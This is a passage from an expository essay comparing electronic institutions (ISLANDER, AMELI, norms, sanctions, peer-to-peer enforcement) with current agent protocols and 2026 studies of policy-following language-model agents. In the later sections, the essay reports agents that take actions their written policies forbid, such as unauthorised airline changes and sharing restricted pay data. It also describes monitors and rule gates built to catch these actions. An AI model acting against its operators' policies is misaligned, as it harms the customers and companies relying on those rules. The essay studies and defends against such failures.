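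| f<sub>T</sub> | Type of each transition: "and" or "or" | |
| f<sub>E</sub><sup>O</sup> | Type of each arc that leads into a scene: new, one, some or all | |
| μ | Whether a scene can have several running copies (0 or 1) | Meeting room: no. Trading room: yes |

At an "or" transition, an agent chooses which of the next scenes to enter. At an "and" transition, agents wait for one another and then enter different scenes in parallel, so one agent can be in several conversations at once.

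The arc types are needed because a single scene specification can have many running copies. An agent that follows a "new" arc starts a fresh copy. With "one" it joins a single running copy, with "some" it joins several that it chooses, and with "all" it joins every running copy.

In the double auction, the trade manager opens a trading room once enough traders in the meeting room are interested in the same commodity. A "new" arc allows this, and the traders could then follow through a "one" or "some" arc. They can change role on the way because the trader role includes both buyer and seller. The specification makes the trader and trade manager roles incompatible, so no agent can bid in an auction it runs.

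A trader that arrives while the room is in w3 is too late to enter, since w3 is not an access state. The monitoring tool shows several rooms running at the same time. In the example that Esteva and colleagues reproduce, one trading room has finished after dealing with two buyers and two sellers, while in another the trade manager is still waiting for someone to arrive.

Dividing the market into scenes also limits what each agent has to deal with. d'Inverno and colleagues argue that this division helps an institution grow, because different groups can carry out the same activity at the same time, and supports privacy, because agents interact only within their own scene.

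### What ISLANDER could check, and what it could not

Software can examine a finite graph before any agent joins. ISLANDER checks the network of scenes, for example whether agents can always reach the exit and the scenes where they have obligations, and runs similar checks inside each scene. According to Arcos and colleagues, it checks that every state is reachable from the initial one, that a final state is reachable from every state, and that the labels use the right vocabulary. It also checks that every element mentioned in the specification is defined. If a designer forgot the edge from w3 to w2, for instance, ISLANDER would report that the auction could never finish.

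Huget and colleagues took this further with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. A model checker searches the possible runs of a finite system for one that breaks a given claim. For each state w<sub>i</sub> of a scene, their tool generates a claim that the designer hopes is false:

□(state = w<sub>i</sub> → □¬exit)

The box means "always from now on", so the claim is that once a scene reaches w<sub>i</sub>, it will never end cleanly. If SPIN finds a run that violates the claim, that run is a way out of w<sub>i</sub>. In the admission scene, a buyer sends a login and password, the admitter accepts or denies the request, the buyer may ask again, and a closing message ends the scene.

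The same example shows that a clean exit guarantees little. Huget and colleagues describe the scene as having several buyers, but their code allows at most one. They may have meant one at a time, or the mismatch may be a mistake. A check for a clean exit would not reveal it, because the scene can end whether it allows one buyer or several.

Timeouts raise a similar problem. According to Esteva and colleagues, the countdown in a state runs out if no valid message arrives. If every new offer restarts the countdown, as their description seems to imply, a seller can keep the trading room open indefinitely by resubmitting the same offer. ISLANDER would still pass the specification because the graph has a path from w1 to the end.

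The developers accepted that checking the structure was not enough, since it could not show whether prices would be fair or whether buyers would collude. *Electronic Institutions Development Environment* (Esteva, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2008) warns that large populations of self-interested agents may produce chaotic behaviour that designers can hardly foresee. The developers' remedy was to simulate the institution with different populations and change the rules if the results were bad. The designers had to write the test agents themselves and make them as similar as possible to the agents that would eventually come, which is hard when the institution is open to strangers.

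### Task states and sessions

On paper, an A2A task looks a lot like a small scene, since it has fixed states and some illegal moves produce errors.

But the task has only two parties, a client and a server. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, lists two real values for the sender of a message, one for each party. If a market's agent acts as the server, buyers and sellers all appear to it in the same role, as clients.

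A2A also leaves the order of separate tasks to the client. *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A documentation, gives the example of a trip to Helsinki. The client books a flight, then a hotel and a snowmobile outing that both depend on the flight, and finally a spa visit that depends on the hotel. All four tasks can share a context identifier, and a message can refer to earlier tasks. These references help the other agent understand the request but, unlike an arc in a performative structure, they don't require anyone to book the flight before the hotel.

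MCP used to have a session with a life cycle. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) divides a connection into initialisation, operation and shutdown. During initialisation, the two sides agreed on a version and on what each could do. All the work took place during operation, and the life cycle did not set the order of that work. The July 2026 version of MCP removed both the session and its life cycle.

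One rule about turns survived and became stricter. A server may now ask a client a question only while it is processing a request from that same client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool that is about to delete three files. The server replies to the call with a request for confirmation and a record of its progress. The client gets the answer, then resends the original call with the answer and the record attached.

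Other current protocols seem similar in this respect. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, classify nine of them by the kind of counterparty, the payload, whether the protocol keeps state during a session, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message schemas are. None of these dimensions concerns procedures for more than two parties. They considered another dimension, which party may start an exchange, but dropped it partly because most of the protocols work the same way. Either side can send messages during a session, but only one side can open it. They chose their sample in July 2025, so they describe MCP as it was before sessions were removed.

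### The same auction over A2A

If a developer runs the trading room over A2A, with the market's agent as the server and the traders as clients, each trader has its own task with the market. The developer then has to combine these tasks into one auction.

| Part of the auction | What A2A provides | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, sellers and a trade manager | Two directions of message, client to server and back | A register of each trader's role |
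| Offers and demands | Text or structured data | Message formats for both |
| One room for everybody | A context identifier that groups tasks | An auction identifier that links the traders' tasks |
| States w0 to w3 | A separate status for each task | A common state, and a rule that rejects late offers |
| Timeouts | No deadline for bidding | A clock |
| No exit during bidding | A client can ask to cancel a running task | A rule about cancellation after a bid |
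| Constraints on values | Nothing specific to bids | Stored bids, and checks such as "more than 0 units" |
| Announcement to all | Updates to each client separately | Code that sends every trader the same contracts |
| Move from meeting room to trading room | References to earlier tasks | A check that the trader registered for this commodity |

A good programmer or a coding model could probably write all of this in a day or two and publish it as an A2A extension. An agent can declare an extension on its Agent Card and mark it as required, so that clients must understand and comply with it. A published auction extension could give traders the roles, message formats and timing before they join. Several markets could share it, so a trader's developer would have to learn it only once.

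Without such an extension, each market's procedure exists only in that market's code, and the developer can make mistakes that a scene would have ruled out. For example, A2A has an operation that lists the tasks in a given context. If the developer puts all traders into one context to represent the room, buyers may be able to read each other's demands unless the market restricts access.

Separate connections also matter more in some auctions than in others. In this double auction, offers wait for the trade manager, so it matters little if one trader receives the result a second later than another. In a fish auction with a falling price, a buyer that checks the price once a second would lose to one with a continuous stream. The developer would need a rule for that as well, or have to accept that the buyer with the fastest connection wins.

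### Is a scene too rigid?

A fixed graph suits auctions better than most other kinds of business. Even in the trading room, a buyer that notices a mistake in its demand has no message for withdrawing it, and a seller cannot ask who pays for delivery. The designer can add edges for such cases, but each one makes the specification more work to write. An agent that meets a situation the designer didn't think of can only wait, leave if the current state permits it, or send a message that fails.

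The field's own answer is declarative protocols, which specify the conditions an exchange must satisfy and leave the agents free to find a sequence that satisfies them. Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh's *Flexible protocol specification and execution* (2002) does this with commitments. It defines how each message changes what the parties owe each other, and an exchange can end properly once nobody has an unfulfilled commitment. In an ordinary purchase, the customer asks for a quote, accepts it, receives the goods and pays. A protocol that fixed this sequence would forbid a merchant from sending a quote that nobody asked for, or shipping to a regular customer before they have agreed on a price, but a commitment protocol can allow both.

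Scenes in Virginia Dignum's OperA have landmarks, results that the conversation must reach, but the agents have some freedom in how they get from one to the next. *Embedding Landmarks and Scenes in a Computational Model of Institutions* (Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, 2008) combines landmarks and scenes in one formal model.

Singh's BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language of 2011, does without states and drawn sequences altogether. Each message lists the information its sender must already have ("in") and the information it creates ("out"). Singh's purchase protocol has a buyer, a seller and a shipper:

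| Message | Sender and receiver | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for quote | Buyer to seller | | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller to buyer | ID, item | price |
| Accept | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | address, response |
| Reject | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | outcome, response |
| Ship | Seller to shipper | ID, item, address | |
| Deliver | Shipper to buyer | ID, item, address | outcome |

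The order of messages follows from the information they need. A buyer cannot accept before it has a price, and the seller cannot ship before it has an address. Each piece of information can have only one value per purchase. "Accept" and "reject" both create the response, so a buyer that has sent one cannot send the other. Each agent can work out what it may send from the messages it has sent and received, so the agents do not need a central record of the conversation's state.

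Software can check such a protocol in advance, as ISLANDER does for scenes. It can check whether two agents could give the same piece of information different values. In the purchase, the buyer's rejection and the shipper's delivery both create an outcome. They cannot conflict, because the shipper needs an address, which exists only if the buyer has accepted. Software can also check whether every exchange that starts can finish.

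MCP has moved towards something similar since it gave up sessions. In BSPL's terms, a shopping basket's identifier is "out" for the call that creates the basket and "in" for the call that adds an item, so the calls have a natural order without any session. MCP's maintainers often find this more powerful than hidden session state, because the model can see the identifiers, reason about them and pass them from one tool to another. But MCP lacks a description of how all the calls fit together that anyone could check beforehand. A tool's schema can require a basket identifier, but it doesn't have to specify which tool supplies one.

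Scenes handle some interactions better than declarative protocols do. In an auction, closing the bidding affects all traders at once, and somebody has to decide which offers arrived in time. A scene handles this easily because it has a common state and a clock, both of which BSPL deliberately omits. An auction also needs some rigidity, because a bidder that could renegotiate the procedure after seeing the result would ruin it for everybody else. The criticism that scenes are too rigid seems right for negotiation, planning and customer service, but mostly wrong for auctions, voting and payment.

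### Protocols that agents write themselves

Language models also make it possible for agents to draw up the protocol themselves. Two of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classify let agents negotiate schemas at run time. With Agora, agents exchange an existing schema or generate a new one before they send the actual data. The Agent Network Protocol, which is intended to become a general standard for agents on the internet, has a separate layer in which agents agree on how to communicate.

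This removes much of the work of specifying every exchange by hand and can cover situations that no designer foresaw. It is less clear how far it extends to procedures. Sander and colleagues put changes to message formats and changes to the structure of a dialogue in the same category, but agreeing on the fields of a booking form is far easier than designing an auction. A model that wrote a scene would also make mistakes, probably the same ones that human designers make, such as a state with no way out. ISLANDER's specifications have a text format with a published grammar, so a checker could find such errors in a generated scene as easily as in one written by hand.

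Two agents can negotiate a protocol that suits them both, but all the bidders in an auction need the same rules. It is more practical to let agents discuss freely first and then follow a fixed procedure. *Life of a Task* describes agents that do this on a small scale, using ordinary messages to settle what the work involves and only then opening a task, which has fixed states. A market could do the same by letting its agent answer any question in the meeting room and accepting only valid offers and demands once the trading room opens.

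## Norms, obligations and sanctions

A scene can stop a buyer from bidding out of turn but cannot make the buyer pay afterwards, so electronic institutions relied on norms for duties such as payment.

### From an accepted offer to a payment

Esteva and colleagues gave all norms in AMELI the same form:

done(s<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ done(s<sub>m</sub>, γ<sub>m</sub>) ∧ e<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ e<sub>k</sub> ∧ ¬done(s<sub>m+1</sub>, γ<sub>m+1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(s<sub>m+n</sub>, γ<sub>m+n</sub>) → obl<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ obl<sub>p</sub>

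The term done(s, γ) means that an agent has uttered a message matching the pattern γ in scene s. Each e is a condition on the values in those messages, and each obl is an obligation to utter a certain message in a certain scene. The obligations apply if the conditions hold and agents have uttered the first group of messages but not the second.

Their example is a buyer who accepts an offer in the double auction and therefore has to pay. If the market has a settlement scene for payments, the norm could look like this:

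done(trading room, accept(buyer, seller, lot, price)) ∧ ¬done(settlement, pay(buyer, seller, lot, price)) → obliged(buyer, settlement, pay(buyer, seller, lot, price))

AMELI splits the norm into an activation rule and a fulfilment rule. When buyer B accepts lot 7 from seller S at €18, the activation rule adds "B must pay S €18 for lot 7" to B's pending obligations and creates a fulfilment rule with the same values filled in. When B sends that payment message, the fulfilment rule deletes the obligation and itself. B's governor runs both rules and notifies B of each new or fulfilled obligation. B can also ask for the list of pending obligations at any time.

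The designer has to choose the values carefully. If the payment message contained only the names and the price, a buyer who bought two lots at €18 each could clear both debts with one payment, because the message would match both fulfilment rules.

The norm also has no deadline, so an unpaid debt stays on the list and the buyer is never officially late. In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum criticised ISLANDER for lacking time limits and for offering no way to write prohibitions, permissions or sanctions as norms. ISLANDER could forbid a message only implicitly, by leaving it out of the scene.

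Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, added the missing parts. In their model, a norm becomes a commitment when its triggering event occurs, with a deadline and two kinds of sanction. Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer must lower the price within a set number of seconds if nobody has accepted the last one. If the auctioneer misses the deadline, it must pay a fine, and the system gains the power to announce the new price itself and lower the auctioneer's reputation. Paying the fine in time extinguishes the violation; otherwise it becomes irrecoverable. The system's use of its powers doesn't affect that status, because the auctioneer isn't responsible for what the enforcers do.

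### Preventing violations or punishing them

AMELI uses regimentation when it blocks a bid that comes out of turn, because the agent cannot break the rule. Under sanction-based enforcement, violations are possible, and the institution tries to detect and penalise them.

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum argue in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007) that a norm must be either regimented, so that agents cannot violate it, or enforced, because writing a rule down has no effect by itself. Enforcement takes further norms that require somebody to look for violations and react to them. In their example of organ allocation in Spain, a substantive norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data, a check norm requires an inspector to make random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for the hospital.

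The inspector might skip the checks, however, so the check norm needs enforcement too. Grossi and colleagues put this in a formula:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

S is the set of norms, and Regiment(S) contains those that agents cannot break. Enforce adds check and reaction norms for the rest. These new norms must also be implemented, so the process stops only when the designer regiments everything that is left or lets some violations go unpunished. Human institutions let some violations go unpunished, for example by treating a supreme court's rulings as final.

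Grossi and colleagues thought a single level of enforcement would be enough for electronic institutions, because the designer programs the referee and can rely on it. They added in a footnote that this would change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. A company that uses another firm's language model as a referee is now in roughly that position.

One of their reasons for allowing violations is that preventing them can be too burdensome. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while each customer opens the parcel, but this would slow down every delivery. They also argue that violations can be useful, but their example is weak: a chess player who makes an illegal move to distract the opponent. A better reason is that rules are sometimes wrong for the case at hand, as when a buyer tries to withdraw a bid after the deadline because the seller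 has mislabelled the lot.

The choice between regimentation and sanctions depends mainly on how much harm a violation does, when the institution can detect it, and how many exceptions the rule needs. Regimentation suits a rule against bidding above the buyer's credit limit, because the loss could be large, the software can compare two numbers before the bid counts, and there are few good reasons for an exception. Sanctions suit late delivery, because the institution discovers it only afterwards, money can usually put it right, and there may be a decent excuse. Harmful violations that come to light late, such as a leak of personal data, are harder to handle. A fine doesn't undo the leak, so it is usually better to restrict who receives the data.

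Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions, because software can block a message but cannot make an agent send one. Designers often avoid this problem by changing the order of events. A web shop takes card details before it ships anything, and the Fishmarket checked a buyer's credit before the bidding. An institution can also collect a deposit when an agent enters and pay the agent's debts from it.

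Sanctions work only if they matter to the agent or its owner. Grossi and colleagues point out that a ban has no effect on an agent that doesn't need to return, and that most programs would not take probation as a warning. Designers cannot know how a stranger's agent will react to a sanction. This may be one reason institutions of the time relied mostly on constraints. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues thought these constraints severely limited the agents' autonomy (*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, 2007).

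### Conflicts, vague terms and hidden acts

Norms can conflict, as in an example that Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues take from Dutch rules on police registers. Article 13.1 requires the system to log every automated procurement of data unless a ministerial decree exempts it. Under Article 13.5, the system does not log a procurement that results from a linkage for which a report exists. The two articles therefore give opposite results when an automated procurement comes from a reported linkage and no decree exempts it.

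Lawyers treat the second article as an exception to the first, but working out such exceptions while the system runs takes too much computation. The engineer can merge the articles beforehand into a single rule that contains the exception, but that rule no longer corresponds to either article, so it is hard to update when the law changes. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues were therefore working on a second solution, in which the engineer keeps the articles separate and marks one as an exception to the other, and a program produces the merged rule.

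To find conflicts between norms, someone has to have all the rules in one place. Fornara and Colombetti mention an auctioneer whose obligations to the auction house conflict with a country's trade rules. Software that checks only the auction house's norms would not find that conflict.

A second problem is that many norms use abstract terms. If an institution has a rule about "personal data", somebody must specify what counts as personal data there. Similarly, the rule on organ allocation doesn't settle whether a patient's birthplace is racial data. According to Grossi and Dignum's *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, norms are worded abstractly so that they can cover many situations over a long time without amendment. A more concrete version is easier to program but goes out of date sooner.

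The third problem is that an institution may be unable to tell whether an agent has complied. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty of the check | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy at any time | Only users with full control may appoint regular users | Check every time |
| Easy with extra records | A buyer must bid at least once before leaving the auction house | Keep a list of each buyer's bids |
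| Too expensive to run constantly | Comparable to security checks on air passengers | Check at random, at night or when the system is idle |
| Impossible for the software, possible for a person | An administrator must correct wrong data | Pass the check to someone with the information |
| Invisible to the institution | Auctioneers send each other undetectable messages | Look for visible signs of the hidden act |

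The last level still causes trouble in current systems. Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, built a filter for the notifications a knowledge base sends to agents about new material. In a test with 1,000 synthetic items and 50 agents, 78 of 158 notifications broke a restriction without the filter, and none did with it. But one restriction bars agents from using certain material for marketing, and the filter relies on each agent's declared purpose. It cannot detect what the agent does with the material afterwards.

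### Norms in ordinary language

Companies now usually give a language-model agent its norms in a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Some model developers also train their models on a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. Both texts are meant to influence the agent's own decisions, something the designers of electronic institutions assumed they could not do. The model can still do what the texts forbid, so neither method is regimentation, and neither text needs to include sanctions.

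Grossi and colleagues considered agents that understand norms and are programmed to favor complying with them. They expected milder sanctions to be enough for these agents, but warned that an institution could not assume that every visiting agent was built that way. The same limit applies to prompts, because a company can write its own agent's prompt but normally has no say over the prompt of a supplier's agent.

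Ordinary language helps with abstract terms and exceptions. A model can judge whether a birthplace counts as racial data in a given case, even if nobody has written a definition. But the agents' owners don't know in advance what it will decide, and another model may decide differently. *interwhen* (2026) reports that its system, which checks a model's work as it goes along, has particular difficulty with guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". Wording can also mislead a model. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models tend to infer an obligation from words like "must", even when the situation doesn't call for one. Giving the models examples and having them reason reduced this tendency.

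### How well models handle explicit rules

To follow a norm, an agent must understand what it implies, apply it to the facts, and remember to do so while doing something else. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, with very different results.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could draw simple conclusions about obligation and permission. The 640 problems covered eleven patterns, such as inferring "not obligatory" from "not permitted". GPT-4o, the best of the five, got 84% right without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. Without examples, it scored 94% when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they went against it.

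One of the weakest patterns was inferring permission from obligation, but some of these errors are debatable. In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health", and the expected conclusion is that you can choose to take care of it. GPT-4o rejected this because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, and many people would agree.

Newer models do well on a related test, Wason's selection task, which resembles an inspector's job. The subject sees several cases and must pick which ones to investigate to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four open reasoning models scored between 67.5% and 100% when the rule stated an obligation, and at least 25 percentage points lower when it merely described something.

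Long rules with many cross-references are much harder. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 44.4%, on 35 tax calculations chosen for their difficulty. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the relevant provisions. In a follow-up study, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file the model could search, instead of pasting it into the prompt. GPT-5.2 went from 30% to 60% on the hard tax cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The weaker Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and some of the open models used about four times as many tokens as the stronger ones. The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models have since appeared, so these scores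 probably understate what the best systems can do now.

An agent can understand a rule and still break it while doing a task. A common test of this is τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company under a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse and others to make the right change in a database. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a fairly small agent model of 26 billion parameters and found that 66.3% of the changes it made for the airline broke the policy, as did 30.8% of those it made for the shop.

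If the clause requiring the customer's confirmation is read as allowing batched changes, the airline figure drops to 36.8%. Nearly half of the violations therefore depend on how one clause is interpreted, which is a reason for caution about compliance rates in general.

Larger models have room for improvement too. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave the agent a second model that reads the conversation, checks each step against the policy and suggests corrections. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rates alone can hide violations, because an agent may skip a required confirmation and still finish the task (*PROBE*, 2026).

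A model sometimes breaks a rule because it lacks a relevant fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. One file in the folder has the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet" but contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. In 60 such cases, five recent models each took the forbidden action 54 to 59 times. Wu and Gong had deliberately removed every hint of the restriction, so the results are weak evidence about the models' willingness to obey. The old problem of hidden facts recurs here, but now the agent itself lacks the information.

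### Turning written policy into rules that software checks

If models read policies well but follow them unreliably, a natural solution is to have a model translate the policy into formal rules once and ordinary software enforce them. Several groups published versions of this approach in 2026. For example, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates prompts, policy documents and MCP tool descriptions into Cedar, a language for access rules. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written text than earlier hand-coded rules did.

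Yu and colleagues measured what goes wrong in the translation. In their system, a language model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block this tool when this condition holds", choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects any rules with structural faults, and the system keeps only the remaining rules that appear in most of the runs. For instance, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights if the reservation is in basic economy. While the agent works, a gate checks every tool call against the rules, using facts from tool results and from what the customer has said, but not the agent's own claims.

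Many of the proposed rules would not have worked:

| Structural fault | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on information that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
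| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The first fault came from a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used to authenticate the customer. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake, and one of its rules would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

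A rule can also be well formed but misstate the policy it came from. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

With the corrected rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the changes the airline agent made, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before, but it completed its tasks more consistently. The gate runs without a language model. These figures cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring, and the gate does not control what the agent tells a customer.

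The translation removes much of the work of writing norms by hand, though a person still has to prepare the list of conditions. It also lets a manager who cannot program compare each rule with the sentence it came from. The older problems remain to varying degrees.

Rules can still conflict because the software mostly checks them one at a time. Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that together block the tools needed to satisfy them, and the gate accepted both because each passes the check on its own. Finding such a deadlock requires searching the whole set of rules, much as ISLANDER searched for a path to the exit.

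Interpretation now happens when the policy is translated into formal rules. The software can confirm that a condition exists and that a tool takes the right information, but not that the condition means the same thing as the clause. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. On DeonticBench, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a Prolog program with examples to follow, its score rose from 6% to 86% on baggage fees but fell from 41% to 22% on taxes. Many of the models' wrong programs ran without errors. In *interwhen*, a model proves that the checking code matches a formal specification, but a model also writes that specification from the policy. The policy language in *Sapien* (2026) leaves some conditions in ordinary language, and a model judges them during the task. This avoids defining those conditions badly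 but loses the predictability that formal rules were meant to provide.

The gate can take hidden facts into account only if someone connects it to the records that contain them. No translation of the sharing policy would have protected the pay guidance in David Liu's folder, because nothing the agent could see mentioned the restriction. Wu and Gong's enforcement software judged 93% of the cases correctly when it had access to a database of documents, people and restrictions, compared with 69% for a filter that looked only at content.

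A gate that can only block actions also does nothing about neglected duties. The car assistant described in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) comes closer to AMELI in this respect. Its policy requires the agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is 100% open, the software generates an obligation to close each one and quotes both obligations to the agent, along with the evidence. This is essentially an activation rule, and the agent still has to carry out the obligations.

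A second model that reads the whole conversation, like the one Kang and colleagues used, can handle vaguer conditions, such as whether a customer really agreed to a change. But when Yu and colleagues rebuilt that system, conversations took 74% longer on average. It probably makes sense to use formal rules for actions that are easy to define and harmful to get wrong, such as refunds and deletions, and a model's judgement for the rest. Grossi and colleagues expected a similar mixture, with a few norms regimented and the rest enforced by sanctions.

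These gates can stop the company's own agent from issuing a forbidden refund because the company controls that agent's tools, but they cannot make a supplier's agent pay a refund it has promised.

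## The software that checks every message

An electronic institution has to check agents that other people own and run on their own machines. AMELI does this by carrying all the agents' messages.

### Inside AMELI

Esteva and colleagues built AMELI as a group of software agents of four kinds:

| Component | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per running institution | Admits agents, starts new scenes, keeps a list of all participants and scenes |
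| Transition manager | One per transition | Sends agents on to the scenes they may enter |
| Scene manager | One per running copy of a scene | Checks each message against the scene's rules and records the scene's state |
| Governor | One per participating agent | Carries its agent's messages and keeps track of the agent's obligations |

An outside agent can communicate only with its governor. It can have any internal design, as long as it can open a channel to the governor and exchange FIPA-ACL messages over it. The agent can make nine kinds of request: three to move around the institution, one to make a statement in a scene, and five to get information, such as the scene's current state or who else is in it. For example, an agent that has lost track of an auction can ask for its current state.

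Several managers handle a trader's move between rooms. When a trader asks to leave the meeting room, the trader's governor checks that the specification has a route for that role, and the scene manager lets the trader leave at the next exit state. The transition manager then receives the trader's request to join a trading room. If the room is already open, that room's scene manager admits the trader at the next access state. If the route requires a new room, the institution manager launches a scene manager for it.

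### One bid, and one refusal

Suppose a buyer in the trading room wants five units at €18. The demand goes through these steps:

1. The buyer sends the demand to its governor.
2. The governor replies "agree", which at this stage seems to mean only that the request is well formed.
3. The governor forwards the demand to the scene manager.
4. The scene manager checks the demand against the current state and the constraints, updates its record, and sends the demand to the trade manager's governor.
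5. That governor delivers it to the trade manager.
6. The scene manager tells the buyer's governor that the demand succeeded.
7. The governor tells the buyer.

That makes seven messages where a direct bid would need one. With *n* addressees, steps 4 and 5 happen *n* times, for a total of 2*n* + 5, or 2*n* + 4 without the "agree". The count is derived from Esteva and colleagues' description, which gives no figure. It is a minimum because the governors and the scene manager also exchange updates to keep a shared view of the scene. When the trade manager announces the contracts to 20 traders, AMELI needs at least 45 messages, compared with 20 sent directly.

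The count doesn't measure how long any of this takes. Messages between components on one machine take almost no time, while messages between distant machines can be slow. Esteva and colleagues call AMELI scalable because JADE, one of the two communication systems it can use, can spread the components over several machines. They report no timings, and there don't seem to be any published measurements of AMELI's speed.

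A refused message takes a shorter path. When the buyer BIGWire asked for zero units at 18 euros, the scene manager rejected the demand and BIGWire's governor reported the failure, which took five messages by the same count. The trade manager never received the demand and the auction's state did not change, but the attempt appeared on the operator's monitoring screen.

BIGWire's governor could in principle have refused the demand at step 2 and saved three messages, since rejecting an order for zero units requires no information about other traders. Other rules need the scene manager. If two buyers accept the same offer at nearly the same moment, each buyer's governor may still show the offer as open, so one component has to decide which buyer accepted first.

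Whoever runs the scene manager can therefore read every bid and could reorder the bids without the traders noticing. Traders at a fish auction place similar trust in the auction house, but they can watch the auctioneer.

### Running the institution on the participants' computers

*Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, a short paper by de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, describes PeerFlow, a peer-to-peer version of AMELI, and gives several reasons for doing without a central server. Ordinary users may not have a server or want to pay for one. They may prefer not to depend on a third party, or not to upload their specifications for reasons of copyright or privacy. A single server may also fail under the traffic if many users join.

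In PeerFlow the governors and scene managers run on the computers that make up the network. Each computer also has a device manager, and the device managers together decide where to launch each new governor or scene manager. In the version that de Jonge and colleagues describe, they chose at random, but the plan was for them to negotiate according to each machine's capacity. Users can publish specifications in a shared database and search it for institutions that are already running.

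Messages in such a network may pass through several computers, so each of AMELI's messages can become more than one. Outside agents could read or alter messages if they were part of the network, so De Jonge and colleagues keep these agents out of it and connect each one directly to its governor.

This protects messages from the agents, but probably not from the owners of the computers. Under random placement, the scene manager for an auction might run on one bidder's laptop, and the paper describes no way to check that the laptop is running the original software. PeerFlow would therefore be a poor choice for a fish auction among competing buyers, but it seems well suited to its intended users, such as members of a social network who want their own rules for a community.

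### A controller beside each agent

Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction uses only the controllers beside the agents, with no scene manager. In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu define a shared law that sets out what happens after each event, such as when a message is sent or arrives. A controller works this out from the event and a small record about its own agent that the agent cannot change.

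In their main example, many clients share a database and each has a budget of queries. When a client with a budget of three sends a query, its controller checks that the budget is above zero, reduces it to two and forwards the query. Once the budget reaches zero, the controller ignores further queries. Clients can give each other part of their budgets. In a later version of the law, if a client makes no query for ten seconds, its controller automatically transfers its budget to a regulator. AMELI's norms had no deadlines, so its governors could not do this.

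A message goes from the sender to its controller, then to the receiver's controller, and then to the receiver. That is three messages instead of one, or 2*n* + 1 for *n* addressees (again a derived count). The total for 20 addressees is 41, not far below AMELI's 45, but no single component handles every message, so a trader that floods the market mostly slows down its own controller.

Minsky and Ungureanu measured a controller on a 296 MHz Sun workstation. It took about 3.5 milliseconds per event and handled between 290 and 390 events a second. They also calculated the added delay over long distances, assuming that an ordinary message takes 100 milliseconds. Running each controller on its agent's own machine would add about 2% to the delivery time, whereas a central coordinator would roughly double it. The 2% figure assumes a faster controller than the one they measured. At 3.5 milliseconds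 per event, the added delay would be about 7%, which is still small.

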